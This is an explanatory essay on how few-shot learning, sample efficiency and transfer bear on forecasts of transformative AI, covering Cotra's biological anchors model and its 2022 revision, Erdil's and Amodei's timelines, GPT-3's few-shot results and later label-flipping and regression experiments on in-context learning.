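# How few-shot learning and transfer to unfamiliar tasks bear on forecasts of transformative AI

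## Fast learning, transfer and forecasts of transformative AI

People learn many skills from little practice and apply what they know in very unfamiliar situations. AI systems have mostly gained their skills from far more data than any person takes in. Researchers who forecast when AI will transform the world disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think quick learning of new things is the main ability AI still lacks, so they would expect the transformation much sooner if an AI learned an unfamiliar skill as quickly as a person does. Others expect AI to transform the world without this ability, so they would have less reason to revise their forecasts.

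### Transformative AI and timelines

Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition appeared in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. A later note from the organisation, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, distinguishes this meaning from looser talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

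Because that wording leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added three narrower descriptions, any one of which would be enough:

- AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that can do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of the transition.

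Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Transformative AI may fall well short of that. Karnofsky allowed for systems that lack many human abilities, such as one that speeds up science enormously by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but is poor at much else. His definition does not require quick learning, so a forecaster who thinks transformative AI must learn quickly needs a further argument.

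A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date at which some stated kind of AI arrives. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, gave one in a written debate with two other forecasters, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's *AI Timelines* (2023). The debaters asked when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely, which is a stand-in for transformative AI and not quite the same thing. Erdil's median was around 2065. He gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175. With the dates rounded, that comes to:

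| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before about 2065 | 50% |
| About 2065 to 2100 | 17% |
| About 2100 to 2200 | 13% |
| After about 2200, or never | 20% |

New evidence moves probability between the rows. Suppose Erdil moved ten percentage points from the bottom row to the second in response to an experiment. His median would stay the same, although he would now think a very long wait half as likely as before. If he moved those ten points to the top row instead, his median would become earlier. People can therefore shorten their timelines in quite different ways, and the median alone doesn't reflect all of them.

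Differences in what forecasts predict cause as much confusion as differences in their shape. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave much earlier dates than Erdil in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He gave roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and 90% within ten. By this he means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can use a computer as an office worker does. The gap between his dates and Erdil's therefore reflects both a difference of opinion and a difference in what they were forecasting.

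### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task.

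Developers then refine the pre-trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on data chosen from one field, such as radiological images, to make it better in that field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. The reward may come from human judgments of the model's answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the model's weights, and the changes remain after training ends.

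When a person uses the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still get better at a task from material in its prompt or current session. Researchers call this in-context learning. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of houses with their floor areas and prices. It continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen, though not very well. Current models can hold about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in context, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading.

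What a model learns in context is lost when the session ends unless some record survives. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested in the 2023 debate that developers could have a model reason aloud about the lessons of its experience and store them in an external memory for later retrieval. This would still be in-context learning, since the notes would affect the model only when they were added back to its prompt. Amodei considers in-context learning somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than what a person learns on the job. When Patel told him that users report worse performance with very long contexts, Amodei attributed this to engineering, saying that a company that trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones should expect some loss.

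A model can learn from its prompt only because pre-training gave it weights that make this possible, so any claim that a model "learned from five examples" leaves out the pre-training. The line between learning from a prompt and learning by changing weights can also be disputed. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model access to its own weights and switched off the usual training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Even if the result holds up, it is weight learning by an unusual route, and the practical question about any demonstration is still whether the weights changed or only the prompt did.

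### Few-shot learning, sample efficiency and transfer

An AI's training distribution is the range of material and tasks that its developers trained it on. If a woman learns to drive in a small car in a quiet town, her training distribution is that car and the streets, weather and traffic she practises in.

The number of hours a person needs to learn to drive competently measures their sample efficiency. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) defines it similarly, as the amount of data a learner must see in a field before working in it fluently. People do well by this measure. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives examples such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours and learning how a new job works.

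Few-shot learning means doing a task after seeing only a handful of examples, as when a driver rents a car with an unfamiliar gear selector, is shown twice how it works, and drives off. Language models usually get the examples in the prompt, so few-shot learning is one form of in-context learning. An agent that improves over an hour of trial and error within one session is also learning in context, but this is not few-shot learning because nobody has shown it worked examples.

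Someone who has learned to drive and can then drive a van in the next town has made a near transfer, because the new task closely resembles the ones she practised. If she takes up sailing, most of her driving habits are useless, because a boat has no brakes and is pushed by the wind. If her driving nonetheless helps her to sail, or to learn sailing faster than other beginners, that is far transfer. Cotra gave the example of humans, who evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah and now use the same brains to design rockets and run companies. Cotra thought language models in 2023 could not transfer skills nearly that far, though they generalised further than sceptics had expected in 2020.

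If a driver masters a car, a van, a motorcycle and a tractor, and finds each one easier to learn than the last, practice has improved her ability to learn. Researchers call it meta-learning when they train a system on many learning problems to improve its ability to learn.

Whether transfer is near or far is a matter of degree and depends on how much the task differs from the training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers disclose little about this data. A task that looks unfamiliar to a person may closely resemble thousands of training examples.

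A system can have one of these abilities without the other. Our driver might get used to any rental car within minutes and still be as slow as anyone else to learn to handle a boat, so she learns quickly only when the task is familiar. The same may be true of a language model when a few examples in its prompt call up a skill it already learned in pre-training. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* expresses doubt about the common claim that language models learn efficiently within their context, and raises the question of whether learning to drive and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem are the same skill.

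A system can also generalise broadly without learning efficiently. Amodei, who worked on early language models at OpenAI, recalled that GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of literary text (fan fiction, as he remembered it), and that getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. Generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which trained on a wide sweep of the internet. GPT-2's wider range came with much more varied data, and Amodei's account does not show that it needed fewer examples to learn any given thing. Patel thinks much the same has been true since. In his 2026 essay, he finds it unclear that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data. If he is right, some apparent far transfer is actually near transfer from a much broader range of training data.

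Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score overstates what a model can do with unfamiliar material, just as a learner driver who has practised the examiner's route may pass without being able to drive anywhere else.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "scaffolding". The same model can score differently in different harnesses, just as our driver would get better results with satellite navigation and parking sensors without becoming a better driver. A higher score may therefore owe more to the engineers who built the harness than to any learning by the model.

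### Does transformative AI need to learn as people do?

On one view, AI must learn quickly to be transformative. Patel told Amodei that he doubted AI would change the world hugely unless it learned on the fly, citing his own hiring. He said a model is about a seven out of ten at picking the best clips from a transcript, but he has no way to keep improving it, whereas a human editor spends months learning his tastes and his audience's. On the opposing view, developers can train AI directly on the valuable work, so it has little need to pick up those skills quickly. Amodei said that pre-training, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses, though he was not certain and his company sells such systems. Cotra had argued in 2023 that the first transformative AI would probably not learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Its training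 would already have supplied much of what is known in human disciplines, and external notes could make up some of the rest.

The first view comes with a dilemma. Developers spend heavily on practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argued that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they will not. Amodei replied that developers want enough variety in reinforcement learning for the model to generalise, and do not aim to cover every skill, just as they did not aim to cover every sentence in pre-training. This is a reasonable reply, but in making it Amodei partly concedes the point, because on this account direct training succeeds partly by producing transfer. The second view therefore still needs some transfer, though less than the first.

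An ability can also affect when transformative AI arrives without being necessary for it. Cotra thought transformative AI didn't require strong in-context learning, but she still counted weak in-context learning as a reason to expect that more scaling and engineering would come first. An AI that quickly mastered an unseen genre of video game, the test the three debaters discussed, would therefore give her a reason to shorten her timeline too. How far anyone should shift their timeline depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such a success is if transformative AI is near than if it is distant.

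## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and its revision in 2022

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, quantified the difficulty of learning new skills. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford it. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, chiefly because she changed her mind about what a transformative model must be able to do.

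The draft runs to over 200 pages with its appendices. Epoch AI noted that the draft had already informed work on AI governance, although few people had probably read all of it. When Cotra announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her estimates as "very much in flux".

Cotra used "transformative AI" in roughly Karnofsky's sense, but with a more precise threshold. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, she said she meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured many copies of a single trained model, not necessarily a full AGI, working everywhere.

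### From the brain to a date

In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others made forecasts of this kind by asking when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become cheap. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that this left out the large cost of finding the right program to run on such a computer, which in machine learning is done by training.

Cotra started from an estimate of the brain's computing power by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, fires about once a second, and his central estimate treats each firing as equivalent to one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Cotra estimated that a transformative model would use ten times as much. It wouldn't need to do everything a brain does, which might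 reduce the requirement by a factor of ten, but she judged that human designs tend to be about 100 times less efficient than evolution's. Eyes, for example, capture more detail than cameras, are smaller and take fewer resources to make.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, or weights, in the network. She assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computation per parameter as existing networks do, which gave about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training data, and her median estimate for a model of this size was roughly 20 trillion data points.

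The computation needed for each data point depends on how long the model must run to get it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas a model that plans a month-long project may get none until the project ends. Cotra's effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model must process to get one useful training signal, measured in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of material a person would process in a second, which for text is three or four words, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA.

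Her formula multiplies these quantities together:

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the model's computation per subjective second (10¹⁶ FLOP), and H is the effective horizon length. KP^α is the number of data points, where P is the number of parameters and the constants K and α describe how data needs grow with model size. Training computation is therefore proportional to H.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one subjective second to several years was plausible. She split this range into three hypotheses. The table gives the median computation for each, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave it, as reported by CeSIA.

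| Horizon | Effective horizon length | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to about 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium | Roughly hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | Up to several years | 10³⁸ | 20% |

The remaining 35% covered three other anchors (based on a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution) and the chance that all the estimates were too low.

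Cotra gave customer service calls as an example of short-horizon work. The horizon would be at most about the length of a call, and she thought it would be much shorter. Much of the training would go into producing sensible English, which provides feedback on nearly every word, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She made a similar case for programming, where developers could reward code that runs and passes its tests. She thought short-horizon models could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do.

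To turn her estimate of the computation required into a date, Cotra projected three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the leading economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. She used the year in which this spending would buy enough computation as a proxy for the year of transformative AI. She told Filan that the real date could be earlier, if a combination of specialised models was enough, or later, if data or training environments ran short.

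### Why quick learning looked expensive

Cotra's main candidate for a long-horizon task was learning new skills. In 2020 she thought that a transformative model would have to master novel skills from little experience, and that meta-learning was the obvious way to build one. Developers would have the model learn an unfamiliar, complex skill from scratch, such as playing a hard video game or using a new type of mathematics, and then apply it. They would repeat this with a great many skills.

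In such training, a whole episode of learning is one data point, because the model gets a signal about how well it learns only after it has tried to learn something. Unless someone found a clever shortcut, Cotra expected the horizon to be about as long as it takes a person to learn the average skill in the set. If that is 30 hours (108,000 seconds), a plausible time for learning to drive, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP for 20 trillion episodes, close to the median for her medium range. With a horizon of one second and the same number of episodes, it gives 2 × 10²⁹.

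This argument raised her median horizon to several subjective hours. It assumes that a model needs as many 30-hour episodes as it would one-second episodes, which in this example comes to nearly 70 billion years of practice. If a model could learn to learn from far fewer episodes, most of the extra training would be unnecessary.

### What a shorter horizon is worth in years

If the right horizon is one second instead of 1,000 and nothing else in the formula changes, the training computation falls a thousandfold, from 2 × 10³² FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹. Effective computation is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor g each year, developers reach the lower requirement log 1,000 divided by log g years sooner.

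Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the growth in Cotra's forecast at 3.6-fold a year and actual growth at 10.7-fold. In the slowest case below, spending and algorithms stay the same, and only chips improve, at the rate Cotra projected.

| Growth in effective computation | Years saved by a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (cheaper chips only) | 25 |
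| 3.6-fold a year | 5.4 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 2.9 |

An assumption about learning can therefore shift the forecast by three years or by 25. The shift is largest once spending reaches its ceiling, because a project that was too expensive during the spending boom then becomes affordable only through cheaper chips and better algorithms.

### The revision of 2022

Two years after finishing the draft, Cotra published new probabilities for transformative AI. They were her overall judgment, not the model's direct output, though the two had been close in 2020.

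| Probability | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | Not given | 2036 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54, which implies a likelihood ratio of about three. She attributed the change both to what she had observed and to what she had worked out by thinking longer, so the ratio doesn't measure the strength of any experimental result.

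Cotra expected her numbers to be volatile, and readers soon noticed that they rose unevenly. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, but added only five percentage points for the next four years and then 20 for the six years after that. She agreed that the 2026 figure seemed a bit high and said she was tempted to move the 10% to 2027 or 2028.

Her top-ranked reason for the revision was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would speed up AI development and so soon lead to the more capable model. For example, if developers were ten years from building an AI scientist and new tools made them ten times faster, they would need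 only one year.

A model that only has to speed up AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Developers can train it on a huge amount of code from public repositories, company archives and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thought and experiment behind it. Machine learning also offers a well-defined set of small changes to try, such as tweaks to a network's structure or training algorithm, so brute-force search can make progress. Cotra still expected AI to eventually learn new skills far more efficiently, but she now thought this would probably come after inefficiently trained coding models, working close to their training distributions, had greatly accelerated AI research.

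In 2022, Cotra wrote that she had seen little sign that meta-learning on slow, difficult skills now took less compute than she had expected, or that ordinary training could match human sample efficiency without meta-learning. Her 2020 model had implied that meta-learning with little compute would not arrive soon, and she thought that had held up.

Some people had pointed to EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from a couple of hours of play each. Cotra replied that the system used those hours mainly to learn how each game behaves, such as that a paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal. A search procedure then chose the moves. She thought a person would learn the same things in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. One reader thought the comparison unfair because an adult has already spent years watching objects move and collide.

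Cotra also named two results that would count as evidence. One was a model that trained on a number of video games and could then play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours' experience. The other was a model that performed well on language tasks after training on no more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. She had seen neither by 2022, but her median still moved ten years. She lowered H in the formula because she had dropped a requirement, while the compute needed to meet that requirement stayed about the same.

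Several smaller changes pushed the same way:

- She gave explicit weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to roughly brain size would be enough. Its horizon would be about one second, against an average of 32 in her original short range.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by nearly a factor of ten.
- She now allowed for profits from early AI products to draw more money into research.
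- Larger models had continued to improve, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

On the other side, businesses had taken up language models more slowly than she expected, and new research suggested that a model of a given size needed more data than she had assumed. She judged these considerations much weaker.

The case for moving Cotra's date by so much depends mostly on whether automated AI research would quickly lead to everything else. One reader argued that computing power holds AI research back at least as much as human labour does, since many recent advances had come from running fairly simple techniques at a larger scale, and replacing the researchers would not make the computers faster. Another reader doubted that small tweaks to existing methods would be enough to automate science. Cotra expected coding models to take over a growing share of a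 researcher's work, perhaps quite rapidly, without any single breakthrough. This is a plausible account of how automation would spread, but it doesn't answer the objection about computing power.

### Objections to the brain comparison and the horizon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

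In 2022 researchers found a more efficient way to divide computation between model size and data. Cotra's framework then implied a later date, because it tied the model's size to the brain and the new method required more data at that size. Readers found it perverse that a more efficient way to train good models should delay the forecast.

One of them suggested that the brain is a poor guide to model size because people must learn from so little data. A human brain may have to be large to get more out of each experience, while an AI with plentiful data could reach the same performance with a smaller model. If that is right, dropping the requirement for efficient learning reduces P as well as H, and a forecast based on brain size predicts too late a date for both reasons.

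*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* accepts that data needs probably grow in proportion to a model's parameters, but disputes multiplying them by horizon length as well. Cotra's own example of customer service lends this objection some support, since a model can learn most of a long task from signals that arrive at every word. In her 2022 revision she went further in the same direction. She thought developers would most likely pre-train a model on short-horizon prediction and then refine it by reinforcement learning with many orders of magnitude less data. A long horizon would then increase the data needed for only a small part of the training.

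Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the plausible dates. A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* went further and compared the framework to a climate model, rather than to a line extended through past temperatures. This reader pointed out that someone who believes data is the real bottleneck can put that belief into the framework and see what follows.

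That flexibility is also a weakness. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of Cotra's opponents in the 2023 debate, recalls changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and getting a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the same framework yields 2030 as easily as 2050, the forecaster's intuition must be determining the result. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted that people often fit models to what they already believe. The framework helps two forecasters find the assumption they disagree on, but they need other evidence to settle the disagreement.

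### How the forecast has held up

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up its own development, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on his work, both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithmic efficiency, which had risen by about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%.

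Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers cannot directly optimise for something nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, the study implies efficiency gains of only about 68% a year, so most of the error came from the choice of evidence. Astral Codex Ten explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier of AI than on easy ones such as matching a 2012 system. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also pointed out that the forecast was overconfident because she used single values for such trends instead of ranges.

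Crox's version of Davidson's model, using the measured growth rates, gives a date of 2030 for what Astral Codex Ten calls AGI. The blog notes that this matches current opinion, but that is weak support because current opinion may also be wrong.

Astral Codex Ten also concludes that the dispute over horizons hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out and the middle one alone would have given nearly the same date. That is true of the average, but the choice of horizon matters more for someone with a firm view about learning. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million, a gap that would take nearly 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold.

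The same retrospective treats the shortest horizon as ruled out because AGI has not arrived, even though AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is making progress on those that take hours. It cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training signal. A model trained mostly to predict the next word might still complete a task that takes a person several hours, which would be evidence that short-horizon training can produce more capable models than Cotra assumed in 2020.

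## GPT-3 and whether examples in a prompt teach a model anything

Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that producing a model that learns quickly would take a lot of computation, because she expected developers to train for it through many long episodes. That same year OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that seemed to pick up small tasks from a few lines of text, although its developers had only trained it to predict the next word. If GPT-3 was really learning from those lines, ordinary training might produce some of this ability without the long episodes. Cotra's estimate still stood if GPT-3 was only recognising tasks it had already practised.

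### What GPT-3 did with examples

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular task on thousands of examples or more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted that people often need only an instruction or a couple of demonstrations. They tested whether a large enough model could perform a task given equally little, without any change to its weights.

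OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and tested them under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as to translate English into French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, such as an English phrase with its French translation. A few-shot prompt contains as many examples as will fit, usually between 10 and 100. The table gives the largest model's accuracy on five of the tasks.

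| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples helped only a little with trivia, since the answer to one question rarely helps with another. They helped far more with arithmetic and most of the word puzzles, which the researchers devised because they were unlikely to appear in the training data. GPT-3 had to recover "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" in one puzzle and "inevitably" from "lyinevitab" in another. It could rarely do these puzzles without examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* takes this as a sign that the model learned them from the prompt, but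 acknowledges that the training data might have contained something similar.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which look more like errors of calculation than of recall.

The results on reversed words are harder to explain if GPT-3 learns from the examples in its prompt. Most people would grasp the rule after seeing "stcejbo" become "objects" once, but GPT-3 solved less than 1% of these puzzles even with 100 examples. This is partly because GPT-3 reads text as tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, so it has to work out the letters inside each one. But it had to do the same in the other puzzles, and examples helped there.

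In a less formal test, the researchers defined invented words and asked GPT-3 to use them. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about owning one and loving to play it at home. It also used "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, in the sentence "we screeghed at each other for several minutes". The researchers reported every attempt, but they made only a handful and gave no score. The task also requires little more than a good command of English, since a model that can write about a violin can write the same sentence with "Gigamuru" as the noun.

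### Why the results could suggest earlier dates

Larger models benefited more from examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy did. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got all of them right. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* called this behaviour surprising and noted that GPT-2, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, mostly lacked it.

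A forecaster could extend this trend. Developers already knew how to build larger models, so if learning from context improved with size, they might get much more of it without any new discovery.

Predicting text has a horizon of about one second. If it also teaches a model to learn new skills, then in Cotra's formula training takes roughly 100,000 times less computation than it would with 30-hour episodes of learning. GPT-3 offered some evidence that it does, but the skills it seemed to learn were ones a person picks up in a minute, and nobody had shown that the same method would work for skills that take 30 hours to learn.

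The main objection is that GPT-3 may not have been learning from the examples in its prompt at all. Its training text contained plenty of French and English, so a few translated phrases probably just indicate which of its existing skills to use. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell called this "task location" in 2021, and it is also known as task recognition, as opposed to task learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* raises the same doubt and describes a spectrum from recognition to learning, with translation near the recognition end and unscrambling words probably near the learning end. It adds that how much people learn from scratch is also unclear.

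A model may get the same few-shot score whether it learns the task from the examples or only recognises it, but the implications for timelines differ. If examples only help a model recognise tasks, its abilities stay within what its training covered, and the date of transformative AI depends on how quickly developers can extend that training to valuable work. If a model can learn tasks from examples, it may be able to do work that nobody trained it for. Patel, who doubts that AI will change the world hugely unless it can learn on the fly, would have a reason to shorten his timeline only if GPT-3 was learning from its examples. Someone who thinks direct training is enough would care less about the difference, because a model that recognises a task and does it well is still useful.

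### Changing the labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations by giving models examples with random labels. In an ordinary prompt for judging reviews, each example review comes with a correct label, "positive" or "negative". If a model learns the task from the examples, replacing these labels with random ones should ruin its performance.

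The experiments used 16 examples per prompt and tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points in nearly every case. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Adding examples beyond about eight made little difference, whether the labels were right or random.

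Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the reviews or questions with unrelated sentences, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. When the researchers stopped pairing inputs with labels, the examples helped little or not at all. Models therefore seemed to use the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, and to rely on pre-training for the rest. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels. They accepted that adapting to a format is learning in a broader sense.

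Random labels had the least effect on MetaICL, a model given extra training in learning from examples. Its score fell by less than one point. The researchers suspect that this training had encouraged it to use easy cues, such as the layout, and to ignore the labels. Meta-learning may therefore fail to produce quick learners, since a model can do well in such training without learning much from the examples.

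However, random labels are a fairly weak test. With two possible answers, about half the labels are right by chance, so the examples don't point consistently to any other rule. A model that can already tell praise from complaint does best by continuing to do so. The result shows that models didn't need to learn from the labels, but it doesn't show whether they could.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that praise was "negative" and complaint "positive", contradicting what the models had learned in training. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level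 of guessing.

The researchers attribute this difference to size. The comparison between OpenAI's models can't establish that, because OpenAI had not disclosed how large text-davinci-002 was or whether it differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since the three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. The smaller ones also largely ignored the reversed labels, while the larger ones' accuracy fell as low as 31%. Labels seem to affect other models too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels on tasks where they had beaten guessing.

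Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed what each label meant. The largest models lost little accuracy. On two harder tasks, judging whether one sentence implies another and detecting hate speech, the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex models rose from chance to over 80% between one version and the next.

These models learned something from their prompts, but most of it was minor. A model that learns to write "foo" for praise has learned a new name for a distinction it could already make. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing an unfamiliar rule when they had models classify inputs by a linear formula, which only sufficiently large models could do.

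Further training can also change the result. Versions of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions did better with "foo" and "bar" than the originals. But when the labels were reversed, their accuracy against the true labels never fell below chance, so they were worse than the originals at following a rule that contradicted their training. Whether a model appears to learn from its prompt therefore depends partly on how it was fine-tuned and on the test used.

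### Models trained on known functions

The researchers in these experiments did not know exactly what GPT-3 or PaLM had been trained on. Others avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on mathematical functions, so they could fully control the training distribution.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs that follow the rule

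y = w · x + noise

and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The researchers trained models on a fixed number of tasks, M, and then tested them on tasks with new values of w.

They compared the models' predictions with two formulas. The first considers only the M tasks from training and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

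Here Eᵢ is the total squared error that training task i would make on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The better an old task fits the examples, the more weight it gets, so this is a mathematical version of task recognition. The other formula, ridge regression, works out w from the examples themselves and can reach values that never occurred in training:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

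X and y contain the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and I is the identity matrix. For linear functions, this is task learning.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the recognition formula and did badly on new tasks. With many more, they came to match ridge regression. The behaviour changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Below that threshold, more practice on the same tasks made a model rely more on recognition. Above it, more practice brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the recognition formula would have scored slightly better on the training tasks.

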